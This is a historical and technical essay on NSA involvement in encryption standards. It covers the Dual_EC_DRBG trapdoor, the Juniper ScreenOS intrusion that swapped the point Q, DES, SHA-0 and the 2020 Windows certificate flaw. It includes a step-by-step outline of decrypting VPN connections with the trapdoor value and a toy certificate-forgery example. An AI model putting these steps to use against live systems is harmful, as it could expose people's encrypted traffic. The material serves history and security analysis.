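The newspapers printed parts of an NSA budget document on the SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project. Among other aims, the project was meant to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". According to the document, the altered systems would be open to interception but would still appear secure to customers and other adversaries. This was an official statement of the agency's aims, written for readers inside the government, but the published pages did not name Dual_EC_DRBG.

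The evidence about the generator itself came from classified memos that the *Times* described but never released. The newspaper reported that the memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, found in 2007. Its first article did not name the algorithm, but the date of the standard and the reference to the two cryptographers made it easy to identify, and the *Times* named it a few days later. According to the memos the *Times* quoted, the agency had called its work on the standard "a challenge in finesse" and eventually "became the sole editor".

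Bernstein and colleagues think the "challenge in finesse" was the American takeover of the ISO draft, which they consider rather blunt. The claim that the NSA was the sole editor is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* applies it to SP 800-90, but Kelsey and Barker wrote and edited that document, and Kelsey's drafting notes survive. Perhaps the memo's author meant the ISO version, or exaggerated the agency's role for an internal audience. Nobody outside the *Times* and the NSA can tell without the memo, which is a good reason to give the quoted fragments less weight than the budget document.

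### How NIST withdrew the generator

Within days, on 10 September 2013, NIST said that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" and reopened SP 800-90 for public comment. That month it also issued a bulletin strongly recommending that nobody use Dual_EC_DRBG until it had resolved the security concerns. In December, a presidential advisory group reviewing the NSA recommended that the government "fully support and not undermine" work on encryption standards.

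NIST (2014) announced on 21 April that it had removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft guidance, leaving the other three generators. It gave two reasons, its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and did not say that the NSA had planted a trapdoor. It urged companies to switch without waiting for the final version, and told federal agencies to ask their suppliers whether products relied on Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST published the final version in 2015 and later changed how it works with the NSA.

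The only thing NIST had learned since 2007, when it declined to act, was that the NSA ran a programme to weaken encryption products and influence standards. The mathematics had not changed. In his December 2013 slides, Kelsey wrote that the news stories had put the earlier discussions "in an entirely new light".

### Did the NSA plant the trapdoor on purpose?

The record shows that the NSA designed the generator, supplied its points and asked that validated products be able to use them. Johnson's email is contemporary evidence that the agency also blocked a safer way of choosing Q. He wrote it years before the public controversy and had no obvious reason to make it up.

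We can only infer that the NSA knows d, but the inference is strong. The best innocent explanation is that the agency's designers picked Q by multiplying P by a random number, threw the number away, and then resisted any change because they had already built devices around the result. That would explain the request about FIPS validation, but not the instruction to Johnson to keep quiet about a method that would have reassured everyone, or the advice to leave in a bias that was slight but, as Kelsey concedes, broke NIST's own requirements. Those decisions, and the reported payment to RSA, make more sense if the agency wanted to keep the trapdoor. Felten, who had access to NIST's account of events, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and the budget document shows that this would have fit the agency's stated aims.

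Lipner read the same material and saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt by NIST – or NSA" to weaken the algorithm. By his own account, he was not writing as a cryptographer, and he concentrated on NIST's procedures. The panel also had limited evidence about the NSA. Nobody from the agency attended the panel's main meeting, and the NSA was reviewing its correspondence with NIST before NIST could release it. Lipner's conclusion is a fair description of NIST's records, but it does little to clear the NSA because those records would not necessarily reveal the agency's intentions.

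Former and serving NSA officials have offered explanations that fall short of a denial. In the May 2014 talk where he challenged critics to demonstrate the attack, Richard George said that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use. He recalled telling the standards writers that nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow, and that others could put in any parameters they liked. In practice, the rule on FIPS validation contradicts his point about parameters, and if the NSA paid RSA to make the generator a default, somebody at the agency did want others to use it. George may still have been sincere, since he worked on the protective side and might not have known what the interception side had planned. A trapdoor also would not have stopped the NSA from using the generator in its own devices if it believed that only it knew d.

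In January 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor. He called its failure to do so "regrettable", but he did not explain how the agency had chosen Q. Later that year, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public comment by the agency on the instruction to Johnson, the payment to RSA or the validation rule. If the agency had destroyed d, it could have said so, but it did not.

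No public evidence shows that the NSA ever decrypted anyone's messages with d. It is also unclear why NIST changed the algorithm in March 2007 in a way that made the trapdoor usable again when additional input is used. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* offers the theory that NIST had added the input for consistency with its other generators, without knowing that this interfered with a trapdoor, and that the NSA noticed and persuaded NIST to change the design. Project Bullrun acknowledges that the change may have been an accident.

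Felten believes that NIST acted in good faith, and the evidence supports him. Steve Marquess, who worked on OpenSSL's version of the generator, suspected that NIST was complicit because validated products had to use the NSA's points. But that rule was already in the X9.82 draft of June 2004, before the group discussed the trapdoor, and nobody revised it when NIST added the appendix on alternative points. Kelsey's question to Johnson also suggests that Kelsey was trying to find out where Q came from, which an accomplice would not have needed to ask.

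## Juniper ScreenOS: how an intruder took over the weakness

Juniper Networks, a Californian network equipment maker, added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's systems and replaced the point Q. Until December 2015 Juniper unknowingly sent customers software containing the intruder's Q, and anyone who knew the matching trapdoor value could decrypt much of their traffic. Juniper's software already contained everything else the attack needed, so the intruder did not have to steal the NSA's secret or solve a hard mathematical problem.

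### What ScreenOS protected

ScreenOS was the operating system for NetScreen firewalls, devices that control which traffic can enter a network. They also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic as it crosses the internet, for example between a bank's head office and its branches. Juniper bought the NetScreen company for $4 billion in 2004. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) lists major banks, nine of the ten top telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department among the customers.

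Most of the technical evidence comes from Checkoway and colleagues, who compared dozens of ScreenOS versions spanning nearly a decade. They reverse-engineered the software without access to Juniper's source code or emails, so they could establish what had changed and roughly when, but not who had asked for it.

### Five changes in one release

ScreenOS 6.1 generated its random numbers with an older algorithm, ANSI X9.31. In October 2008 Juniper released version 6.2, which added Dual_EC_DRBG and changed several other things.

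| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | What the change gave someone who knew d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of seeds for X9.31 | unpredictable events inside the device | Dual_EC_DRBG | a generator whose state they could recover |
| How often X9.31 gets a new seed | every 10,000 calls | every call | Dual_EC_DRBG running every time |
| Loop counter | private to one routine | shared by two routines | raw Dual_EC_DRBG output, because X9.31 never ran |
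| Length of a nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | enough output to recover the state |
| When the device makes nonces | when it needs them | in advance, usually before the keys | a way to break a connection from its own traffic alone |

Juniper kept the standard's P but used its own Q, so the d for the standard's points would not have worked on its firewalls. This protected customers only if nobody knew the d for Juniper's Q, and Juniper has never explained how it generated that Q.

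The shared counter did the most damage. When ScreenOS needed random bytes, one routine set the counter to 0 and called a second routine to reseed X9.31. The second routine put 32 bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG into a storage area, copied them into X9.31 as its new seed and key, and left the counter at 32. The first routine was then supposed to overwrite the storage area with X9.31's output, eight bytes at a time, while the counter was below 32. Because the counter was already at 32, it overwrote nothing, and ScreenOS used the raw Dual_EC_DRBG bytes. In version 6.1, the reseeding routine could not change the counter. Even with the shared counter, reseeding at the old interval would have exposed raw output only once in 10,000 calls.

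A programmer named Willem Pinckaers spotted this in December 2015. Several experienced researchers had already read the code, knowing it probably contained a bug, and missed it.

The two sides of a VPN connection agree on keys using a protocol called Internet Key Exchange (IKE), during which each sends an unencrypted one-time value called a nonce. IKE allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes. Most devices use 20, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from more. Recovering the generator's state takes about 26 bytes, so the old nonces would have been too short. The new 32-byte nonces contained 30 bytes from one point and two from the next, which was ideal for an attacker.

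The advance supply of nonces mattered because someone who knows d can use a nonce to predict the generator's later output but not to recover its earlier output. The attacker can therefore break a connection from its nonce only if the device made the nonce before the secret key. Version 6.1 prepared keys in advance but made nonces on the spot, so the nonce always came after the key. Version 6.2 also queued nonces, and it filled that queue first. In a simple configuration, the device's first four random values became nonces and the next two became keys. The first connection used value 1 as its nonce and value 5 as its key, and the second used values 2 and 6.

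A device could still generate a key before the nonce used in the same connection. This might happen if a busy device exhausted its queues, or if a device that used several types of key had leftover keys older than any nonce in the queue. To decrypt those connections, the attacker would have needed a nonce from earlier traffic.

Most of the five changes have an ordinary explanation, although they fit together so well that they look planned. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues measured Dual_EC_DRBG at about 125 times slower than X9.31 in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, which would be a good reason to prepare nonces in advance. The counter could be a programming mistake. Version 6.3 also added new types of key that may have made the attack slightly harder, which a saboteur would have had no reason to do. But nobody has explained why ScreenOS needed longer nonces, or a second,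 much slower generator when the first already worked. We cannot tell from the software alone whether anyone at Juniper meant to create the weakness.

### The intruder's Q

Someone altered Juniper's source code before the company released ScreenOS 6.3.0r12 in August 2012 and 6.2.0r15 that September. As far as the researchers could tell, the intruder changed only the x-coordinate of Q and the expected output of the generator's self-test. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q would have lost access on every firewall that received the update. Whoever chose the new Q presumably knew its d, since there was little other reason to replace the original.

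Someone also added a hard-coded password to Juniper's code that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator. The researchers found it in a release from April 2013. Bloomberg reports that the same hackers added it in 2014, which cannot be right if the release date is correct. The researchers warn, however, that their sources for dates do not agree exactly.

On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. It urged customers to update and warned that they had no way to tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic. Its emergency patch put back Juniper's own Q and left Dual_EC_DRBG in place. Matthew Green noted on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), that Juniper's original point might also have been malicious. If so, the patch restored access for whoever had generated that point. In January 2016, after the press had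 covered the researchers' findings, Juniper announced that it would remove the generator.

### Decrypting one connection

The two ends of a VPN connection agree on a key using Diffie–Hellman. Both know a prime p and a base g. The firewall picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p, and the other side picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, so both get g^(ab) mod p. With p = 17 and g = 3, a firewall whose secret is 6 sends 15, and a client whose secret is 7 sends 11. The firewall computes 11^6 mod 17, the client computes 15^7 mod 17, and both get 8. Real connections use numbers hundreds of digits long, so an eavesdropper who sees only the two public values cannot feasibly find the shared one.

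ScreenOS took its secret number from the same generator as its nonces. An eavesdropper who knows d can therefore proceed as follows.

1. Take the firewall's nonce from the recorded traffic and use it to narrow the generator's state to a few candidates at most.
2. Run the generator forward from each candidate and try its outputs as the firewall's secret number. The right one reproduces the public value that the firewall sent. In the small example, the attacker would recognise 6 because 3^6 mod 17 is 15.
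3. Raise the client's public value to that power, which gives the shared secret, and derive the first set of keys from it.
4. Use those keys to decrypt the second phase of the exchange, in which the two sides agree on the keys for the traffic itself. If the firewall picks another secret number for this, run the generator forward again or attack the new nonce.
5. Decrypt the traffic.

Whether this works also depends on how the two sides prove their identities and on which version of IKE they use.

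| Version of IKE and proof of identity | What the attacker needs besides d |
|---|---|
| version 1, digital signatures | nothing |
| version 1, shared password | the password |
| version 1, public-key encryption | the attack fails, because the nonces are encrypted |
| version 2, any method | nothing |

IKE version 2 is easier to attack than version 1 because it uses the shared password only to check identities, while version 1 mixes it into the keys. A strong password would have protected a version 1 connection, but an attacker who has recovered the Diffie-Hellman secret can test password guesses without contacting the firewall. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues give the example of a commercial VPN service that told its customers to enter "vpnserver" as the password.

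The researchers tested this on a Juniper SSG 550M they had bought. They generated their own Q, for which they knew d, put it into ScreenOS 6.3.0r12 with a matching self-test answer, and corrected a simple checksum. The device accepted the altered software because nobody had installed the certificate it needs to check Juniper's signature. They then set up three VPN configurations: version 1 with a shared password, version 1 with a signing certificate, and version 2 with a shared password. They connected to each with ordinary VPN software and recorded the traffic.

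They decrypted every connection using only the packets from that connection. For version 1 with a password, they already knew the password, so they did not have to guess it. The test shows that the intruder's two small edits were enough to make decryption possible, but not that the intruder ever decrypted anything. Nobody has publicly identified a customer whose traffic the intruder read.

### The assurances that failed

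Juniper and its customers had several reasons to think the random numbers were sound. One was that NIST had approved Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper Networks (2020) told Congress that it "relies heavily on NIST and its standards" when it designs products. But the algorithm's safety depended on who had chosen Q, and neither Juniper's Q nor the intruder's came from the NIST standard.

The device also tested the generator by giving it fixed inputs and comparing the output with a stored answer, as the FIPS procedure recommends. This kind of test catches faulty hardware and damaged files. The intruder replaced the stored answer together with Q, so the altered generator passed. Even if the intruder had left the stored answer alone, the test could have detected only the change to Q, not whether somebody knew the d for the original.

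The second generator, X9.31, was a better safeguard in principle. If ScreenOS had passed the output of Dual_EC_DRBG through it, an eavesdropper would never have seen the raw bytes, and even the holder of d could not have used the known attack. Engineers often recommend this arrangement when they do not fully trust a generator. The safeguard failed because X9.31 never ran in the default configuration.

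FIPS validation should have caught that. An accredited laboratory had tested the SSG 520M and 550M running ScreenOS 6.2.0r3, and sec-certs' *SSG 520M and SSG 550M*, an entry in a database of security certificates, dates the first validation to 18 August 2009. NIST's published record does not list Dual_EC_DRBG among the approved algorithms. Members of Congress later asked Juniper why its application had left out the generator but declared several other approved algorithms, in a letter reprinted in cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020).

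Juniper Networks' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2012), written for the validation of a later version, is wrong about the same thing. According to the policy, X9.31 generates the firewall's Diffie–Hellman secrets and gets its first seed from "a variety of internal sources". Anyone who relied on the policy would not have known that the product contained Dual_EC_DRBG. The policy also lists a self-test for X9.31, but a test that called X9.31 directly could pass even if X9.31 never ran in normal use.

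Juniper's omission made the laboratory's job harder, but it doesn't fully excuse the laboratory. Checkoway and colleagues point out that the laboratory certified the product based on X9.31 without noticing that X9.31 never ran. They suggest that laboratories trace every random byte back to the function that made it, which would have exposed the fault. NIST has since moved the certificate to its historical list, but the recorded reason is the general retirement of older random number generators.

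Juniper's code left one trace an outsider could have found. A bug dropped leading zeros, so the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. In a random nonce, each of those bytes has a 1 in 256 chance of being zero. The chance that a thousand random nonces would have no zero in either position is (255/256)^2000, or about 1 in 2,500. An eavesdropper could use this pattern to identify ScreenOS traffic, but it would not have helped a customer discover the intrusion, because it was the same with either Q.

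Juniper itself gave the last assurance in October 2013, after NIST had advised against Dual_EC_DRBG. It published a note saying that ScreenOS used the generator in a way that "should not be vulnerable", because ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. By then Juniper had been shipping the intruder's Q for more than a year, and X9.31 had been idle for five years. Juniper probably believed what it published, since it had not yet found the intrusion. But even after worldwide news coverage prompted it to look hard at the generator, Juniper got both facts wrong and left the generator in place for two more years.

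### Who asked for Dual_EC_DRBG

Juniper has revealed very little about its decision to adopt the generator. *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, quotes a 2016 message in which Juniper told security researcher Andy Isaacson that it had installed Dual_EC_DRBG as part of a "customer requirement". Isaacson and others suspected the customer was a US government agency, because no other government was known to have insisted on the algorithm. Juniper told Congress that it had never investigated why it adopted the generator. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

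A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the customer was the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, and that it had made Dual_EC_DRBG a condition of certain future contracts. The employees said that some engineers knew of the suspected back door and were worried, but that Juniper went ahead because NIST had approved the algorithm and the customer was large. The Defense Department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

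The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with Juniper's statements and with what RSA reportedly did for $10 million. It leaves two things unexplained. If the Pentagon wanted an approved algorithm, Juniper had every reason to declare it for FIPS validation, but did not. And if the NSA wanted to read the traffic of Juniper's foreign customers, a Q that Juniper had made itself would have been useless to the agency. Perhaps worried engineers chose a new Q as a precaution, or perhaps the NSA supplied that Q too, though no one has published evidence that it did.

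In January 2021, members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had requested Dual_EC_DRBG, the different points, or Extended Random, the proposal for longer random values in web connections. The Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch published their questions. FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021) reports that the lawmakers gave the agency until 26 February to reply. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the inquiry and sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, later told Bloomberg that the NSA had refused to answer his questions.

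In 2018 NSA officials told Wyden's staff about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, which may have answered this question. According to Wyden's spokesman Keith Chu, by October 2020 the NSA said it "cannot locate this document". The NSA declined to comment to Reuters. If Chu's account is right, the NSA either lost its own study of a serious failure or was unwilling to show it to a senator on the committee that oversees the agency.

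### Who changed Q

In a July 2020 letter to Wyden, Juniper blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to read and change the ScreenOS source code, but it did not name a country. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had concluded it was China. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had seen, named APT 5, a hacking group that security researchers link to the Chinese government.

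In statements to both news organisations, China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. Reuters noted that the Chinese government has long denied involvement in any hacking. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* noted in January 2021 that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible. The press reports agree with each other, and China is the most likely culprit on the public evidence. But that evidence is secondhand, and the reports may all rely on one investigation, which Juniper commissioned and has not released.

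Bloomberg also describes how Juniper missed the intrusion. In 2012 the company discovered that hackers had stolen a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Its investigators took this for ordinary trade-secret theft and played it down when they reported it to the FBI and the Defense Department. They did not realise that the hackers had soon returned and reached the server where Juniper prepared new versions of ScreenOS for release.

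### What happened to "nobody but us"

As far as anyone knows, the d for the standard's points has never leaked. If the NSA holds it, the agency has kept it secret, but Juniper's customers were still exposed. In a 2021 thread that Muffett reposted in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, Green described how an intruder could "rekey" such a system by changing 32 bytes in a poorly secured code repository. Debates about back doors had mostly concerned theft of the secret key, but the Juniper intruder changed the code so that a different key would work. A forecast of how long access will stay exclusive therefore also has to cover the security of every company that ships the product.

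Juniper told Congress that Dual_EC_DRBG had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Green conceded to CyberScoop that this was technically true, because the hackers did not use the generator to get into Juniper. A defender of NOBUS could also point out that someone who can edit a company's source code can plant any back door, and that the hard-coded password, which had nothing to do with Dual_EC_DRBG, also went unnoticed for more than two years.

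The two back doors were not equally useful. The password required the intruder to log in to each firewall, which left a small record unless the intruder erased it. The new Q let the intruder read traffic without touching the firewall. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding this ability to a product without an existing weakness would generally require extensive changes, any of which a reviewer might notice. At Juniper, the intruder replaced one meaningless-looking number with another. The generator made the break-in far more valuable and much harder to detect, although it did not let the intruder in.

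The doctrine was also supposed to keep Americans safe from weaknesses that the NSA exploited abroad. But US agencies and companies used these firewalls, and according to a letter to the NSA quoted by FCW, an adversary probably controlled the back door for about three years. Nobody has shown that the NSA knew about this. If the agency did hold the d for Juniper's original Q, it would have been locked out of one updated firewall after another from 2012, and could have worked out why.

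Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA changed its rules after the Snowden leaks. They said the agency must now weigh the possible damage before it seeks a back door in a commercial product, and arrange for some warning in case an adversary discovers and manipulates the back door. This position is more realistic than Hayden's because it assumes that exclusive access can end. But by the officials' account, the NSA still seeks such back doors, and Wyden's aides say it has refused to give them even the gist of the new rules.

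## DES and other cases in which the NSA's advice improved security

The NSA has also strengthened products that it could have left weak. The best-known example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data and which banks worldwide soon used. The agency helped strengthen the cipher's design, but it also pressed for a short key, which eventually made DES breakable.

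### Why the standards bureau turned to the NSA

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, set out to find a cipher for sensitive government data. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the project, few people in business or universities knew much about encryption. Ruth Davis, who ran the bureau's computing institute, therefore asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates. A public call in May 1973 produced nothing suitable. IBM responded to a second call in August 1974 with a cipher based on Lucifer, which it had already supplied to Lloyds Bank to secure cash machines.

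A partly declassified internal NSA history describes a disagreement over whether to help with DES. A good standard might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was listening to American government and defence industry telephone calls on a large scale. This supported the codebreaker Frank Rowlett's old argument that securing your own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's.

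After the NSA decided to take part, its staff debated how to limit the damage. They asked whether a standard could resist everything except a massive search through the keys, yet be weak enough for someone with very expensive equipment to attack. They also saw that a single dominant cipher might drive out competitors and leave the agency fewer systems to worry about.

### The S-boxes and the suspicion of a backdoor

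DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, splitting them into two halves and scrambling them over 16 rounds. In each round it combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight substitution tables called S-boxes, and adds the output to the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The rest of DES only moves bits around or adds them together, so without the S-boxes an attacker could find the key with simple equations like those that broke the five-cell shift register. This makes the S-boxes a natural place for a designer to plant a backdoor.

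IBM changed its S-boxes during the NSA's evaluation. Walter Tuchman, who led the design, told a public workshop that he had changed them to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. IBM would not publish all its design criteria, and said the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information from the testing. Critics suspected that the agency had weakened the S-boxes or hidden a trapdoor in them. As with the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, they could see the values but not how those values had been chosen.

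In 1978, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the public summary of a classified study. The summary concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. Critics, who could not read the full study, were not satisfied.

### What differential cryptanalysis revealed

Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the victim's machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits. Suppose a and b are the six bits that reach an S-box from the two messages, and k is the part of the key that DES adds to each. Then

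(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ means adding bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ without knowing either of them. For any given difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. If most of those pairs produced the same output difference, the attacker could predict how the difference would pass from round to round, and work back from the final result to the key.

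Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's designers had known about this method by 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules allowed at most eight of the 32 pairs to share an output difference, so a prediction for one S-box is right no more than a quarter of the time. Other rules made differences spread to more S-boxes, which forces the attacker to get many predictions right at once. The best pattern left to an attacker involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and its probability each time is

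7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

or about 1 in 234. The attack needs this to happen six times in a row. Since 234^6 is about 1.6 × 10^14, the attacker needs roughly that many messages, which is also Biham and Shamir's estimate. The victim's machine would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text of the attacker's choosing. In practice, it was easier to try every key.

Coppersmith helped design DES and wanted to defend it, but anyone can check the public S-boxes against the criteria he described. Academics had already worked out several of these criteria by 1976. IBM had kept them secret, after talks with the NSA, because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The secrecy therefore helped the NSA's interception mission, but it also made DES look suspicious even though its S-boxes were sound.

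The NSA's share of the credit is less clear. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports a talk by Richard George, the official who later challenged critics to demonstrate the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG. George, who had been on one of the evaluation teams, said "We had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough. The Senate committee wrote that the agency had only "indirectly assisted", and Coppersmith describes the design as IBM's work, with technical advice from the NSA. George admitted that the surviving notes do not all agree. But none of these accounts supports the suspicion that the agency weakened the S-boxes.

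The designers of DES did not anticipate linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needs less text than Biham and Shamir's attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. Coppersmith says that one of IBM's rules helped DES resist linear cryptanalysis, and that a stronger version of the rule would have helped more. The attack was still harder than trying every key.

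### The pressure for a shorter key

The real weakness of DES was its short key. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The Senate committee's milder summary said that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions. The summary did not mention that the agency had wanted an even shorter key, or that its staff had discussed keeping an expensive attack possible.

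Critics saw the danger immediately because the number of possible keys was easy to calculate. At a workshop in August 1976, NBS officials said their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would need only a day.

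In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours. Its machine cost less than $250,000 and tried 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, the three key lengths under discussion in the 1970s would have given very different levels of protection.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, which the NSA wanted | 2.8 × 10^14 | 53 minutes |
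| 56 bits, the compromise | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits, the starting point | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |

On average, the search takes half as long. An agency with the NSA's budget could presumably have built such a machine many years earlier. EFF built its machine to rebut American officials who still claimed that governments could not read DES messages, or that reading one would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. DES had no known trapdoor, but by the late 1990s its users were relying on misleading official assurances about its security.

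Because the S-boxes were sound, users could make up for the short key by using Triple DES, which encrypts each block three times with two or three different keys. This raises the effective key length to 112 or 168 bits. NBS and Tuchman knew about this option in the 1970s, although NBS did not emphasise it when answering the critics.

### The unexplained correction to SHA-0

In the 1990s the NSA designed a standard for a hash function and then corrected it without saying why. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short digest, which was 160 bits long in this standard. A digital signature usually covers the digest instead of the whole file. Two files with the same digest are called a collision. If a forger can find a collision between a harmless contract and a fraudulent one, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Finding a collision by trial and error in a 160-bit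 hash takes about 2^80 steps.

The government adopted the function, now called SHA-0, in May 1993. The following April, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in their own formula and that it would issue a correction. Neither agency explained the flaw, and the correction was tiny. SHA-0 expands 16 words of 32 bits each into 80 words, computing each new word from four earlier ones:

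w(i) = w(i−3) ⊕ w(i−8) ⊕ w(i−14) ⊕ w(i−16).

The corrected function, SHA-1, also rotates each new word one place to the left, moving the leftmost bit to the right end.

In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. The expansion therefore amounts to 32 separate copies of a small calculation with 16 input bits, and an attacker can search all 65,536 possible inputs for useful patterns. In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998), Chabaud and Joux used this to design an attack that needs about 2^61 steps, some 500,000 times fewer than trial and error. SHA-1's rotation mixes the bit positions, and their method gave no advantage against it. They called this "strong evidence" that the change had improved security. Both worked at a French military research centre, so they had little reason to favour the NSA.

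Researchers produced an actual collision in SHA-0 in 2004 but did not produce one in the full SHA-1 until 2017. A company that had refused to accept unexplained changes from the NSA in 1994 would have kept SHA-0, the weaker function.

### The Windows certificate flaw

In January 2020 the NSA published *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers*, a warning about a flaw it had reported to Microsoft. The flaw let Windows 10 and two server versions accept forged certificates, the digital documents that websites and software publishers use to prove who they are. An attacker could pose as a trusted website or make a malicious program appear to come from a trusted company.

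The forgery relies on the same elliptic curve arithmetic as Dual_EC_DRBG. A certificate authority's public key is its secret number times a base point on the curve. Windows checked that a certificate's public key matched the authority's, but did not properly check which base point the certificate used. On the toy curve from earlier, suppose the authority's secret number is 3 and the base point is (5, 1), so its public key is (10, 6). A forger who cannot work out the 3 can declare (10, 6) to be the base point and use 1 as the secret number, because 1 × (10, 6) = (10, 6). The forger's public key then matches the authority's, so Windows accepts the forger's signatures.

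Attackers could exploit the flaw without a trapdoor value. The NSA warned that skilled attackers would understand the flaw very quickly, and Schneier notes in *Critical Windows Vulnerability Discovered by NSA* that someone demonstrated the attack in less than 24 hours.

Anne Neuberger, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said the agency had reported flaws to Microsoft before but was taking public credit for the first time, to rebuild trust with security researchers. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA*, the agency looks especially closely at software that the US government plans to use. Neuberger did not answer when reporters asked how long the NSA had known about the Windows flaw, so the agency may have exploited it before reporting it.

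Schneier was inclined to believe the NSA's explanation. Vesselin Bontchev, commenting on his post, thought the agency had given up very little, because forged web connections would fail on other operating systems and the flaw could not be used to fake a Windows update. Bontchev may be right about the motive, but Windows users got the fix either way. We also can't infer from a single disclosure how many other flaws the agency kept to itself.

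### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

| What the NSA did | Main users | What outsiders could check | Who could exploit the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| helped strengthen the DES S-boxes | US agencies and banks | the tables, but not the reasons until the 1990s | anyone who discovered differential cryptanalysis |
| pressed for a shorter DES key | US agencies and banks | the number of keys, immediately | anyone who could afford the machine |
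| corrected SHA-0 | US agencies and companies | the change, and its benefit four years later | anyone who found the attack |
| reported the Windows flaw | US agencies and the public | the flaw, once Microsoft had repaired it | anyone who learned of it |
| weakened Crypto AG's machines | foreign governments | their own machines | the NSA, its partners and other skilled codebreakers |
| promoted Dual_EC_DRBG | US agencies and companies worldwide | that a trapdoor was possible, but not whether anyone held d | whoever held d |

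The NSA seems to take more care when Americans depend on a product. George said that DES "had to be as good as advertised" because the US government and American banks would use it, and the NSA recommended it to the Federal Reserve for transferring money. But American agencies and companies also used Dual_EC_DRBG, so a product isn't safe just because Americans use it.

A better explanation is who else could exploit the weakness. A foreign codebreaker who discovered differential cryptanalysis, the SHA-0 attack or the Windows flaw could have used it as well as the NSA could, and in all three cases the NSA helped remove the weakness. It weakened products when it expected to have an advantage that others lacked, such as inside knowledge of Crypto AG's designs or, probably, the value of d in Dual_EC_DRBG. DES is the most useful comparison because the NSA both strengthened and weakened the same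 product, for the same users, in the same period. It helped protect DES against differential cryptanalysis, which a clever mathematician could have exploited, but pushed for a short key, which only a rich organisation could exploit. The short key was an early bet that "nobody but us" could use a weakness, and within about 20 years a small charity could afford the attack.

Outside scrutiny helps, but more slowly than its supporters sometimes suggest. Kostyuk and Landau attribute the rarity of breaks in approved standards largely to public vetting, and George doubted that the NSA could have hidden anything in DES that outsiders would not find. Yet for over a decade outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had changed the S-boxes in good faith. DES gave academics a serious cipher to study, which helped train the people who later did such checking and ended the NSA's near-monopoly on expertise.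 Even those academics could not establish whether the NSA held d, the secret number that would let it predict Dual_EC_DRBG's output.

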